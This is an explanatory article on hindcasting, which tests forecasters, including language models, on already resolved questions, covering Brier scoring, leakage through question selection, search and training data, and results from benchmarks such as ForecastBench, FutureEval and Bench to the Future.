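# Hindcasting: testing forecasters, including language models, on questions whose answers are already known

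## What a hindcast is and how one is run

Hindcasting tests a forecaster on questions that already have answers. The tester picks a past date, called the as-of date, shows the forecaster only information that was available by then, asks for a probability and compares it with what happened. A question "resolves" on the day its answer is settled as Yes, No or a number, and this settling is called its resolution. Hindcasting is also called "backtesting", "pastcasting" or "retrospective forecasting". *Hindcast* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) describes the target as a counterfactual, the probability a language model would have given at the as-of date, before anyone knew the outcome.

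The alternative is a live test, which asks about future events and scores the forecasts once the questions resolve. ForecastBench, a public benchmark for language models, works this way. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) call live testing the gold standard in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*. The answers cannot leak because they do not exist yet. But a live test can last months or years, so it is no use to somebody who wants to compare two prompts this afternoon.

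A hindcast gives a score straight away. Epoch AI's *BTF-3* page describes a current one from FutureSearch, a company that builds automated forecasters. It has 1,907 resolved questions, which AI agents research in a frozen corpus, a stored copy of web pages from before the questions resolved. But the score may be unreliable, because later information can reach the forecaster through the choice of questions, search results or a model's training data. This is called leakage, and it usually makes the forecaster look better than it is. Preventing leakage also takes work that a live test does not need. FutureSearch stores the content of 10,000 to 20,000 web addresses in advance for each question, according to its *Backtesting with LLMs*.

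### Which forecasters it suits

The word comes from oceanography. During the Second World War, researchers worked out how to predict ocean waves from wind, at first to help plan the invasion of North Africa. Engineers later applied the same method to old weather maps to estimate past waves that nobody had measured, and Arthur (1951), in *Wave Forecasting and Hindcasting*, gives this as the origin of the term "wave hindcasting". For the US Army's Corps of Engineers, two forecasters and three clerks computed three years of deep-water waves off California in about four months. Merriam-Webster's *hindcast* entry still has this older sense, a calculation of probable past conditions. Arthur warned that the results were only as reliable as their agreement with actual observations. In forecasting tests, "hindcast" refers to that comparison between results and observations.

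Statistical models are easy to hindcast. For example, a rule might count a company as undervalued when its market price is less than ten times last year's earnings. The tester lists every company that met the rule at each past date and works out what an investor would have earned by holding them. As FutureSearch points out, such a model has no knowledge of later events to forget, because it works only from a fixed set of signals. A good result can still mislead, since a rule tuned to past data may have fitted noise.

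However, the data themselves can contain later information. Statistical agencies revise their figures for years, so a tester who downloads today's version of an old series gives the model numbers that nobody had at the time. Stark and Croushore (2002), in *Forecasting with a Real-time Data Set for Macroeconomists*, found that forecast errors can look "deceptively lower" on the latest data than on the data available in real time. McGuckin and Ozyildirim (2004) recount a 1991 finding by Diebold and Rudebusch that the US index of leading economic indicators performed well in its revised form but failed to improve forecasts in a real-time test. As an example from company accounts, Paleka and colleagues cite Enron, which drastically changed its 1998–2001 earnings in 2002, after which many databases no longer carried the original figures. For economic data, testers can avoid the problem by using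 stored "vintages", snapshots of what was available at each past date. Croushore and Stark (2001) built a data set of these.

People are hard to test with hindcasts because they usually know how events turned out. A trader who knows the result of the 2016 Brexit vote cannot say what she would have done before it. *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* (Zou, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) makes the same point about training, since nobody can now practise by estimating how likely the Soviet Union's collapse looked from 1980. A person could still take a hindcast on events so obscure that she never heard the outcome, but for most questions worth asking, the only fair record of her forecast is one she made at the time. Hindcasts therefore tend to take their human comparison from forecasting platforms, which store what users predicted while a question was open.

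A language model falls between the two. It is software, so a tester can run it a thousand times on the same question, but it learned about the world in training and cannot set that knowledge aside on request. A hindcast is possible because the model has a knowledge cutoff, the date after which the developer says the training data contain little or nothing. FutureSearch gives the example of Claude 4.5 Sonnet, whose cutoff was July 2025. With web access off, the model had no information on who won the New York mayoral election that November, so the election made a usable question.

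The usable window runs from the model's training cutoff to the present, which for a good recent model is often only a few months. Using earlier questions means testing an older, weaker model. Ye and colleagues note that each new model trains on data closer to the present, so this year's training data covers events that were still in the future for last year's models. Questions that fairly tested an older model can therefore end up testing its successor's memory.

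### The Brier score

The usual measure is the Brier score. For one question it is $(f - o)^2$, where $f$ is the forecast probability of Yes and $o$ is 1 if the answer was Yes and 0 if it was No. The score for a whole test is the average over questions, and lower is better.

On 17 April 2023 the forecasting platform Metaculus opened a question on whether SpaceX's Starship rocket would lift off before 1 May. The users' first recorded combined forecast was 0.725. The question resolved Yes on 20 April, so that forecast scores $(0.725 - 1)^2 \approx 0.076$. If the rocket had not lifted off before 1 May, the same forecast would have scored about 0.526. Answering 0.5 to every question always scores 0.25, so that is the score of a forecaster with no skill.

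The score rewards honesty. If an event has true probability $p$ and the forecaster reports $f$, the expected score is

$$p(1-f)^2 + (1-p)f^2 = (f-p)^2 + p(1-p).$$

The first term on the right is zero only when $f = p$, so reporting the true probability is the best strategy. The second term doesn't depend on the forecast. Even a perfect forecaster averages 0.21 on events that happen 70% of the time, and close to 0 on events that are nearly certain. Brier scores from different sets of questions are therefore not comparable, because one set may contain more toss-ups.

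The more informative comparison is with other forecasters on the same questions and dates. Most hindcasts use the crowd forecast, which is either the combined probability of a platform's users or the price on a prediction market. Metaculus, for instance, takes a weighted median that counts each user's later forecasts more heavily. The crowd is hard to beat, even for a small group of top forecasters. Metaculus found that an ensemble of all its forecasters consistently beat ensembles of only its best five, ten or thirty.

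### A language-model hindcast, step by step

Autocast, the forerunner of today's tests, was built by Zou and colleagues from 6,707 questions on three forecasting platforms. They added more than 200 gigabytes of news, sorted by publication date, so that a model could read only articles from before the outcome. They called this "retrodiction". Their best model answered 65% of the true/false questions correctly, compared with 92% for the crowd and 50% for guessing.

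Two years later Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, ran the hindcast that much later work starts from.

**Questions.** They collected 48,754 questions from Metaculus, Good Judgment Open, INFER, Polymarket and Manifold. They removed ill-defined and overly personal questions, along with those on Polymarket and Manifold that had drawn little activity, and split multiple-choice questions into Yes/No ones. That left 5,516 binary questions. The 914 test questions all opened after 1 June 2023, later than the stated knowledge cutoffs of the two models in the final system (April 2023 and September 2021). The 4,602 training and validation questions all resolved before 1 June 2023, and the team discarded any question that opened before that date and resolved after it. The paper misprints the date as June 2024 in one place.

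**As-of dates.** Each question gets up to five forecasts, at dates the team computed from the day the question opened and the day it was due to close:

$$\text{date}_k = \text{begin} + (\text{close} - \text{begin} - 1)^{k/5}, \qquad k = 1, \dots, 5.$$

For a question with a 70-day window, about the average in the data, the bracket is 69. Its fifth root is about 2.3, and the successive powers of that root give forecast dates of about days 2, 5, 13, 30 and 69. The dates are concentrated near the start because questions are often most active soon after they open, and because some are settled long before their official closing dates. If the question resolves on day 42, the tester drops the forecast for day 69. Across all questions, 86% of the dates remained.

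The five dates are computed from the official close, so they reveal nothing that was not public on opening day. Spacing them between opening and resolution would give every question the same number of forecasts, but it would leak the answer. A question of the form "Will this happen by 30 June?" resolves early only if the thing happens. If it resolved on day 42 of 70, the last forecast would fall on about day 41, and a final date so far short of the close would mean Yes. A model fine-tuned on thousands of such examples could learn this pattern without anyone noticing. Dropping day 69 is harmless because a live forecaster would also know that the question had already resolved.

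**Search.** For each as-of date, a language model writes search queries about the question and its sub-questions. The system sends them to two news services to find articles published between the question's opening and the as-of date. GPT-3.5-Turbo rates the articles for relevance and summarises those it rates highly, and the forecasting models receive the top 15 summaries.

**Forecasts.** GPT-4-1106-Preview makes three forecasts, one for each of three prompts. The best prompt asks it to restate the question, argue both sides, weigh the arguments, and check its answer for overconfidence and against historical base rates. Three more forecasts come from a version of GPT-4 that the team fine-tuned on reasoning that led to better forecasts than the crowd's on training questions. To avoid teaching overconfidence, they kept only examples within 0.15 of the crowd's probability, so the fine-tuned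 model learned partly to stay near the crowd. The system combines the six forecasts with a trimmed mean, which limits the effect of extreme values.

The team averaged the Brier scores across the dates for each question, then averaged those results across questions. They scored the crowd forecast on the same dates.

### What the results amounted to

| Forecaster, all 914 test questions | Brier score |
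|---|---|
| Always 0.5 | 0.250 |
| Best single model, no search | 0.208 |
| Full system | 0.179 |
| Crowd | 0.149 |

The crowd improved on the no-skill score by 0.101 and the full system by 0.071, roughly 70% as much. Search helped the system more than fine-tuning did. Without fine-tuning the system scored 0.186, and without either its score worsened to 0.206. The system put 71.5% of its forecasts on the correct side of 50%, compared with 77.0% for the crowd.

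That crowd figure is far below Autocast's 92%, and Halawi and colleagues take this as a sign that their questions were harder. Timing probably explains part of the gap. Zou and colleagues used the crowd's last forecast before a question closed, when most of the news was already available, while Halawi and colleagues averaged over dates starting a few days after a question opened.

The system did beat the crowd on a subset of forecasts. On the validation questions, the team had noticed that the system did relatively well when the crowd was unsure (between 0.3 and 0.7), at the first three dates, and when the search found at least five relevant articles. They then applied these conditions to the test set, where the 22% of forecasts that met all three scored 0.240, against 0.247 for the crowd. Choosing the conditions on separate data was the right procedure, but the margin is small. Halawi and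 colleagues put it at more than 1.5 standard errors, below the usual threshold of about two, and they say their standard errors are probably too small because the forecasts are not independent. Both scores are also close to 0.25, the score for always forecasting 50%. And one of the conditions depends on the crowd's forecast, so the system could not have picked these questions by itself.

"Near human level" meant that an automated system scored within 0.03 of an aggregate of many people's forecasts, which is generally stronger than any one person's. This was new at the time. The crowd was still ahead, and because the standard error on each score was 0.003, its lead over the whole test set was not noise. The result also did not show how the system would do on open questions. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of analyses by Metaculus, notes that most claims of parity with the best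 human forecasters came from hindcasts and had not been reliably reproduced in large live tests. In the second quarter of 2025, more than a year after the paper, a team of professionals still clearly beat the best bots in Metaculus's live comparison.

These models have long been superseded. On FutureSearch's 2026 leaderboard for the 1,515 binary questions of BTF-3, Claude Sonnet 5 ranked seventh with a score of 0.139. Because the questions are different, the difference between 0.179 and 0.139 does not measure how much forecasting models improved in between.

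## Choosing the questions and reading the score

A hindcast can only include questions whose answers are already known, and this restriction can reveal some of the answers. Suppose a tester in 2025 wants to include a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in April 2026, so if she were still alive, the question would be unresolved and the tester would have to leave it out. The tester can include it only because she died in 2022, which makes the answer No. A forecaster can therefore infer the answer from the test's 2025 date, without any information about her health. Paleka and colleagues, who give this example, call the problem logical leakage.

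For other questions, a forecaster can infer that the answer is Yes because the question resolved before its deadline. Halawi and colleagues collected questions that had resolved by January 2024, including ones such as "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?" That question could not have resolved No before 2036, so its answer must be Yes. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the dataset had resolved early in this way. They put the share at 10% or more in PROPHET, a 2025 benchmark by Tao and colleagues whose questions had all resolved by August 2024.

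Even a 3.8% share of giveaway questions can matter, because the differences between forecasters are small. Suppose Halawi and colleagues' system scored 0.179 on these questions, the same as its overall average. Recognising all of them would have improved that average by about 0.007, a little under a quarter of its distance from the crowd's score. The system could gain this only if it knew, or had learned in training, that it was answering old questions.

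Testers can avoid this problem by including a question only if they could have checked every possible answer by the grading date. In practice, this means selecting questions by deadline, regardless of when they resolved. A question that resolved early can be used once its deadline has passed, so the one about the Queen became usable in April 2026. This rule excludes long-range questions. If a model's usable window is six months, its hindcast can only contain questions with deadlines inside those six months, and skill at short range may not carry over to longer forecasts.

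### Questions written from the news

Forecasting platforms have few good questions for such a short window. On Manifold, where users can ask anything, more than half of the questions that resolved each month in the second half of 2024 had fewer than 12 forecasters. Some of these were questions like "Will I lift weights today?" Filtering by number of forecasters removes them, but it also removes sensible questions that resolved too quickly to attract many forecasters.

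Some testers therefore have a language model write the questions from news articles published after the tested model's knowledge cutoff, as Dai, Teehan and Ren did in *Are LLMs Prescient?* (2025). One of their questions is whether, in early November 2024, somebody in Detroit will find a body in a trash can on one particular block of Omira Street. Nobody would have asked that in October. The question exists only because a newspaper reported the body, so the answer is Yes. Paleka and colleagues estimate that over 90% of the questions in the dataset are this specific, though they call the judgement subjective.

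News reports favour things that happened, so questions written from them tend to have the answer Yes. A newspaper reports that schools in Nevada are closing this week, but not that schools in Washington are staying open. A sensible forecaster would give the event in the trash-can question a probability close to zero and, because it did happen, get a Brier score of nearly 1, the worst possible. A forecaster that has learned that the questions come from news reports would say Yes and score very well. The bias can therefore make a good forecaster look worse than it is, as well as make a bad one look better.

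Some questions are also left out. If a company shuts down in early 2025, journalists stop writing about it, so a question generator working from later news will probably never produce a question about its third-quarter 2025 revenue. That would have been a good question in 2024, with an answer of zero.

Paleka and colleagues measured how well such shortcuts work. They trained DeBERTa, a small language model released in 2021, to pick answers from the wording of the questions alone, and tested it on later questions than those it had trained on. On Dai and colleagues' four-choice questions, where guessing gives 25%, it reached up to 80% accuracy. When the team regenerated the questions with a newer model and better prompts, DeBERTa still reached 55%. On Yes/No questions that people had written, balanced so that guessing gives 50%, it reached 55% for Metaculus and 59% for Manifold.

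Anyone building a question set can easily check it with a classifier that knows nothing about the period. If the classifier does well, a good score from a large model on the same questions is weak evidence of forecasting ability. Adding near-copies of each question, altered so that they resolve the other way, partly fixes this. It balances the Yes and No answers but leaves the wording as odd as before.

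### How the mix of questions shapes the score

Even clean questions can favour one kind of skill over another. Paleka and colleagues give an example with 100 questions. Fifty are coin tosses, and the other fifty concern rare events that each have a 5% chance. A forecaster who knows only these base rates expects 0.25 on the coin tosses and $0.05 \times 0.95 = 0.0475$ on the rare events. Now compare two specialists:

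- One foresees every rare event perfectly and has no insight into the coin tosses. Her average is $(0.25 + 0)/2 = 0.125$.
- The other knows nothing special about rare events but gets the coin tosses down to 0.15. His average is $(0.15 + 0.0475)/2 \approx 0.10$.

One forecaster wins comfortably on the Brier score, even though the other named in advance the two or three disasters out of fifty that would happen, which many users would value more. The Brier score leaves so little room for improvement on rare events that no amount of skill at predicting them can make up for the gap on the other questions. Reporting scores for the two groups of questions separately would reveal the second forecaster's skill.

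A forecaster can do perfectly on calibration, another common measure, without distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones. She is calibrated if the events she puts at 10% happen about 10% of the time. If one of 100 cardinals will be elected pope, giving each a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated but useless. If a better-informed forecaster gives five front-runners 10% each and the rest about 0.5%, and one of the five is elected, her calibration looks worse because one in five of her 10% forecasts came true. But her Brier score is better, at about 0.0085 against 0.0099.

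Wrong answers in the dataset also distort scores, particularly the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. A confident miss can lower this score without limit, so a few misgraded questions can dominate it. Paleka and colleagues work out a case in which true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and a fraction $\eta$ of the answers is flipped. A forecaster who never goes below $2\eta/(1+2\eta)$, or above 1 minus that, then scores better than one who reports the true probabilities. With 3% of answers wrong, the lower limit is about 5.7%. An error rate of that size is realistic, since an earlier paper by Paleka's group reported 1–5% when an AI search tool graded the paper's generated questions.

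### Shared causes and repeated tuning

Suppose a forecaster in September 2024 has to answer a hundred questions about American politics and economics in 2025. Many of the answers depend on who wins the presidential election in November. An honest forecaster averages over both possible winners, but a bold one who assumes a particular candidate has won and answers every question accordingly will look exceptionally skilled about half the time.

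A toy model makes the trade-off exact. Somebody flips a hidden fair coin. If it lands heads, each question resolves Yes with probability 2/3; if tails, with probability 1/3. To anyone who has not seen the coin, every question is 50:50. Paleka and colleagues use the logarithmic score, and the expected Brier scores give the same order:

| Forecast on every question | Coin lands heads | Coin lands tails | Average |
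|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (calibrated) | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 2/3 (bets on heads) | 0.222 | 0.333 | 0.278 |
| 1/3 (bets on tails) | 0.333 | 0.222 | 0.278 |

The calibrated forecaster has the best average score but never comes first when both bettors take part. Adding questions makes this worse, because it reduces the luck in individual answers, so the result depends on the coin. The winner scored 0.222, but its expected score on the next test is 0.278.

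If a tester compares thirty models with different political biases, the top one is likely to be a model whose bias happened to fit the period, even if no one was gambling on purpose. It is unclear whether current models bet consistently enough for this to matter much. Human contestants certainly do, and the winner of one 2022 forecasting contest admitted to choosing answers to maximize the chance of winning, at the expense of accuracy on each question.

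Tuning on one question set selects for luck in much the same way. A tester changes the prompt, reruns the hindcast, keeps the change if the score improves, and repeats the process. Suppose twenty prompts are equally good and each score carries independent noise of 0.003, the standard error in Halawi and colleagues' test. The best of the twenty will look about 0.006 better than it is, which is close to the 0.007 improvement their full system got from fine-tuning. Real prompts are tested on the same questions, so their scores share much of their noise and the exaggeration is smaller, but a tester can also try far more than twenty prompts, which makes it larger.

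The remedy for both problems is to test on several separate periods, choosing the method on some and reporting the score on others. Paleka and colleagues add that the as-of dates must differ too. If one set of questions resolves in early 2025 and another in late 2025, but both ask for forecasts as of September 2024, a single election held after that date can affect the answers in both sets. A recent model's window of a few months is barely long enough for two independent periods.

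When hindcast questions are used to train a model, their order also matters. A model that has learned who won an election has also learned something about who won the primary, so a question about the primary no longer tests foresight if it comes later in training. Sorting the questions by date prevents this, but then the model has always been trained on what happened just before each question, so it practices forecasting only a short way ahead.

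No one knows how much these flaws have distorted published results. Paleka and colleagues concede that they have no proof that accounting for the flaws they found would lower any system's claimed performance. They also accept that rankings may still be right when the absolute scores are wrong. If every system gets the same giveaway questions right, all the scores improve and the order stays the same. The order changes only if some systems exploit the giveaways more than others, which is hard to rule out from a table of averages.

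### ForecastBench

ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs, is a live test, so it has no logical leakage. Every night it collects questions from nine sources (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, *ForecastBench*, 2025). Four are the forecasting platforms Metaculus, Manifold, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. The other five are the conflict database ACLED, the economic databases FRED and DBnomics, Yahoo! Finance and Wikipedia. The system uses data from these five to fill in question templates, such as whether a country will have more riots next month than its recent average.

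A new round starts every two weeks. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) announced a redesign, and each round since then has had 250 "market" questions from the platforms and 250 "dataset" questions from the templates. The two halves count equally, and new models appear on the main leaderboard after 50 days. A faster preliminary board scores only dataset questions. In March 2026, four Google DeepMind entries ranked above the human experts on the preliminary board. By April, three of them had dropped back as more questions resolved, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026).

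Paleka and colleagues point out that 3,220 of the question bank's 6,402 questions came from ACLED, all of them in one of two templates. Karger and colleagues designed each round to draw equally from every source, which reduces the effect of this imbalance. But half of the current score still comes from template questions, which reward looking up a data series and working out how often it rises, and language models are good at that.

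The models are compared with superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments. In July 2024 the superforecasters answered 200 questions and clearly beat the best model. Later models have answered different questions, so the institute adjusts each Brier score for difficulty. On market questions it subtracts the market price's own Brier score. On dataset questions it estimates difficulty statistically from the forecasters' results. In October 2025 superforecasters had an adjusted score of 0.081 and the best model, GPT-4.5, had 0.101, although they had answered none of the same questions.

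By July 2026, systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Cassi's system also ranked above superforecasters on market questions, the first system to do so. For its overall score, the test of equal accuracy gave a p-value of 0.41, which is easily consistent with equal accuracy. The institute warned that the human forecasts were two years old and that extrapolating from them gets less reliable with time. It planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026.

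Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the superforecasters had worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas they normally discuss and revise them. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the comparison. But the objection is fair, because matching individuals' one-off forecasts from 2024 is easier than matching a team that discusses and revises its forecasts.

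### Copying the market price

A more serious doubt is whether the market questions measure a model's own forecasting, because models on ForecastBench's main leaderboard see the market price in their prompts. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5 mostly repeated that price. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices, and it gave the exact figure on 26 of 122 questions. Cassi's system used the price more explicitly. If its own forecast was far from the market's, a language model reviewed the difference and could adjust the forecast. Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds report in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* that this step improved the score by nearly 0.01 in an early 2026 version.

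In a hindcast, a model can copy a prediction market's odds even if the tester never shows them, because it may have seen them in training or may find them by searching. For example, people began betting on Manifold in May 2023 on whether AI would win a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. If a model tested on that question agrees with the crowd, its agreement is weak evidence of its own forecasting ability.

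The obvious benchmark is the score a forecaster would get by copying the market price given in the prompt. Dominus (2026) calculated this score in *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis of ForecastBench's public data. ForecastBench now reports an index on which a perfect forecaster scores 100 and one that always answers 50% scores 50. On 11 August 2026, copying the price would have scored about 70.9 on market questions. Superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi 76.6, but three quarters of the leaderboard's entries were at or below the copying score. ForecastBench's own baseline models typically scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, so they would have done better to copy it unchanged.

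Dominus also compared 527 entries with a tougher standard, the market price on the day forecasts were due, which was ten days newer than the price in the prompts. Of these entries, 442 did significantly worse than the newer price, and none did significantly better after a correction for running so many tests. Without the correction, Cassi and the superforecasters did significantly better. There is a case for testing only those two, because both had already been singled out in public, but the superforecasters' result rests on only 57 resolved questions. The superforecasters' index on market questions also fell from 80.3 to 75.6 between April and August, with no change in their forecasts, because the pool of questions had become harder, so index values from different dates are not comparable.

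Paleka and colleagues suggest measuring a system's edge over the crowd. A tester can then give the system the past market price, because repeating it gives the system no edge. A tester can also average the system's forecast with the market's and check whether the result is more accurate than the market alone. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reports such a test on 1,610 questions from busy prediction markets. The system was slightly less accurate than the market, but the combination was more accurate than the market, so the system's forecasts contained information that the price did not.

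### FutureEval and the Metaculus Cup

Metaculus runs a second large live test, FutureEval, in which developers' bots compete on new questions each season and a team of ten professional forecasters answers some of them. Because the human forecasts are new, the comparison doesn't require extrapolating from 2024. The table gives the professionals' lead over a team of the ten best bots, in points per question (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*).

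| Season | Professionals' lead |
|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | 11.3 |
| Q4 2024 | 8.9 |
| Q1 2025 | 17.7 |
| Q2 2025 | 20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | 1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | 0.26 |

The summer lead is statistically indistinguishable from zero (p = 0.935), but one season is too small a sample to establish equality. For spring, Metaculus gave a 95% interval from a professional lead of 4.87 points to a bot lead of 2.37. Even a 4.87-point lead is far below the lead of a year earlier. Professionals still took the top four individual places in the summer. A team of all 274 bots lost by about 12 points, so the near-tie applies only to the best systems.

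Bots have also done well in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on 20 August 2026 a bot was leading the summer edition and bots held five of the top ten places. Scepticism about parity claims based on hindcasts was justified in 2024 and 2025, but by late 2026 live tests supported parity for the strongest systems.

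They supported it for ordinary questions about whether something will happen by a certain date. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, notes that, about a year earlier, models did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a market crash. He also says the best human and AI forecasters have been too cautious about AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics by the end of the year, and it solved one.

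## Keeping later information out of the search

Even when the questions are well chosen, a forecaster that searches the web may find the answer. The usual precaution is to limit the search engine to results from before the as-of date. Paleka and colleagues searched for Nihon Hidankyo, the Japanese group that won the Nobel Peace Prize in October 2024, with results limited to January through September of that year. One result, with a stated publication date of 14 January, still highlighted the prize.

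### Why date filters fail

A date filter goes by the date attached to a page, but the owner may have changed the text since. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues collected examples of this and related leaks while auditing searches for old Metaculus questions (*Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, 2026). One question, opened in November 2021, was whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024. Google's filter returned a missile-launch database dated 2017 that included launches up to 2023. It also returned a 2016 article whose own text contained no later information, but a list of related articles next to it mentioned a launch in December 2023.

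Checking the date printed on the page doesn't solve this, because that can be wrong too. One page marked as last updated in 2020 mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023. A page can also reveal an answer by what it leaves out. For a question about whether the US and Iran would be at war by 2024, the filter returned a CNN timeline of their conflict from 1951 to 2025 that listed no war, so a model could infer that the answer was No.

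Many pages have no date. *ForecastGym* (Tao, Li and Fan, 2026) recorded live search results for open questions and found dates on only 36.8% of the documents, so a tester who discards undated pages loses most of the legitimate evidence. Of the dated documents, 6.7% had dates later than the day the team retrieved them. These were typically previews of sports events, which carry the date of the event and are later replaced by the site with the result.

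Even if a search engine returns only old pages, its ranking can also leak later information, because today's algorithm ranks them. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with results limited to before December 2018, the results prominently featured the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became world-famous only with the Covid pandemic. A search for "jan 6" limited to before 2020 returned pages about US politics, a connection that became strong only after the events at the Capitol in January 2021. Paleka and colleagues infer that the ranking is the cause, but they can't confirm it because nobody can rerun Google as it was in 2018. If they are right, the ranking of old pages can show a forecaster which topics later became important.

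### How much leaks, and how much it helps

El Lahib and colleagues took 393 Metaculus questions that resolved between 2021 and 2025 and set each question's as-of date to the day it opened. A language model wrote 10 to 20 search queries per question. With Google's date filter on, these queries returned 38,879 pages, about a hundred per question. The team did the same on DuckDuckGo for 389 of the questions.

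The open-weight OpenAI model gpt-oss-120b then graded every page for leakage from 0 to 4. A 3 meant major leakage, enough for a strong inference about the answer, and a 4 meant the page revealed the answer. On Google, 71% of questions had at least one page graded 3 or higher, and 41% had at least one graded 4. On DuckDuckGo, the figures were 81% and 55%.

Two people also graded 134 of the pages. The model gave the same grade 76% of the time, counting 0 and 1 as the same, and most disagreements were between neighbouring grades. This agreement rate may be slightly too high, because the team had used these pages to check its grading prompt while refining it. But the result does not depend on fine distinctions between grades.

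A question counts as leaking if even one page in a hundred leaks, and many forecasters read far fewer than a hundred pages. Halawi and colleagues' system, for example, passed 15 article summaries to its forecasting model. Leakage was also less common for recent questions: about 46% of the pages Google returned for questions opened in 2021 contained some later information, compared with 27% for questions opened in 2025.

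To measure the effect on scores, El Lahib and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b forecast the same questions with different sets of pages.

| Pages given to the model | Pages per question | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.244 |
| No later information | 73.5 | 0.242 |
| Grades 2 to 4 | 9.6 | 0.128 |
| Grades 3 and 4 | 4.8 | 0.108 |
| Grade 4 only | 2.6 | 0.129 |

The fall from 0.242 to 0.108 is not an estimate of average inflation, because the test used only 93 questions, chosen because at least one page gave the answer away. The model also saw only the leaking pages, whereas a real search would mix them with dozens of clean ones. The same model had graded the pages, so it may have been unusually good at using the leaks it had found.

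The ForecastGym experiment comes closer to measuring the average effect of leakage, because Tao and colleagues did not choose questions because they showed leakage. They sampled 60 prediction-market questions from September 2026. They saved the results of two searches for each question while it was open, then reran the searches with a date filter after it settled. Gemini 3.8 Flash made forecasts from both sets of results.

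| Search service | Questions whose results all but stated the outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Tavily, saved live | 10% | 0.224 |
| Serper (Google results), filtered later | 43% | 0.194 |
| Tavily, filtered later | 60% | 0.137 |
| Exa, filtered later | 92% | 0.080 |

The 10% for live results comes mostly from outcomes that were already public and from false alarms by the AI judge. Compared with the live score, the filtered searches improved the Brier score by 0.030 to 0.144. The smallest improvement was not statistically significant, but it is as large as the gap between Halawi and colleagues' system and the crowd. Sports made up more than half of the ForecastGym data, and match results are easy to find online, so the inflation may be smaller for other subjects.

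Exa's score of 0.080 should have made any tester suspicious, because the market price on the last date before the event scored 0.176 on the full set of 144 settled questions.

### What each remedy costs

The easiest remedy is to have a language model read every page and remove those that contain later information. The model will miss some of these pages, and removing the others can bias the set that remains. Suppose an article from March predicts that a bill will fail, and in June the newspaper updates it to report that the bill has passed. The original article would have misled a forecaster in March, but the filter removes it because of the June update, so the forecaster does better in the hindcast than it would have done live. Paleka and colleagues give this as a reason not to rely on filtering, even when the filter works as intended.

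Filtering also doesn't stop later information from affecting how the search engine ranks the remaining pages, which can itself hint at the answer. Paleka and colleagues suggest using a search method with no knowledge of the world, such as TF-IDF, which matches the words in a query and gives rare words more weight. Another option is an old embedding model, which matches passages by meaning and was trained on text written before the as-of date. Both may find worse pages. In ForecastGym, Gemini scored 0.227 when it read all the evidence collected on a question so far, and 0.249 when it read only what BM25, another keyword method, retrieved from that evidence.

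A frozen corpus is more reliable because a page stored in June cannot contain news from July, whatever date it carries. But someone has to store the pages before the questions resolve, and the forecaster can find only what was stored. A frozen corpus also doesn't prevent memory leakage, so testers need new questions and new pages as models' knowledge cutoffs advance.

The score also depends on what the tester stores. Tao and colleagues sent the same initial queries to four search services every two days, and four in five of the web addresses appeared in only one service's results. Switching services changed Gemini's score by up to 0.043, while the best and worst of the four models they compared differed by 0.027. ForecastGym replays saved search results, so even their ranking can't reveal later information, but its forecasters can't run their own searches.

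### Bench to the Future

FutureSearch's Bench to the Future (BTF) lets the forecaster search freely within a frozen corpus. *Bench to the Future* (Wildman, Bosse and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first edition, which had 299 questions. *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) describes the second, BTF-2, which has 1,417.

AI agents wrote the questions in October 2025. According to FutureSearch, they started from 2,500 seeds taken from news articles and company revenue forecasts, and drafted up to seven questions from each. Other agents made the drafts precise and checked them. The questions were about events up to the end of December, so nobody knew the answers yet, which avoids the bias of writing questions from later news. FutureSearch stored about 10,100 web pages per question, a total of 16.2 million documents, and later removed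 questions that were ambiguous or whose answers could already have been known.

In the test, an agent gets a question, a simulated date and a search tool called RetroSearch. RetroSearch sends each of the agent's queries to Google through a live service and drops every result that is not in the store. A small language model then writes new snippets from the stored text, and the agent receives the list in Google's usual format. The agent typically reads 5 to 20 pages in full before giving a probability.

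This keeps later text out of the pages, but today's Google still ranks them. Wang, Wang and Deng (2026) point out in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* that pages made prominent by later events can rise to the top of the results, and that the same query can return different results in different runs. FutureSearch acknowledges the problem, but the size of the problem is unknown.

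Claude Opus 4.6 did best among the single models on BTF-2, with a Brier score of 0.131. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.143, GPT-5.4 0.151 and Grok 4.20 0.165. Since 27.3% of the questions resolved Yes, answering 27.3% every time would have scored about 0.198.

Liptay and colleagues also tested the models' judgement separately from their searching, by giving all four the same research summaries, compiled earlier from the live web, with no further searching allowed. Opus's score worsened to 0.153 and Gemini took first place with 0.141, so Opus's lead had come from its searching. Gemini scored almost the same as when it did its own research in the frozen corpus, which suggests that the corpus gave it enough information.

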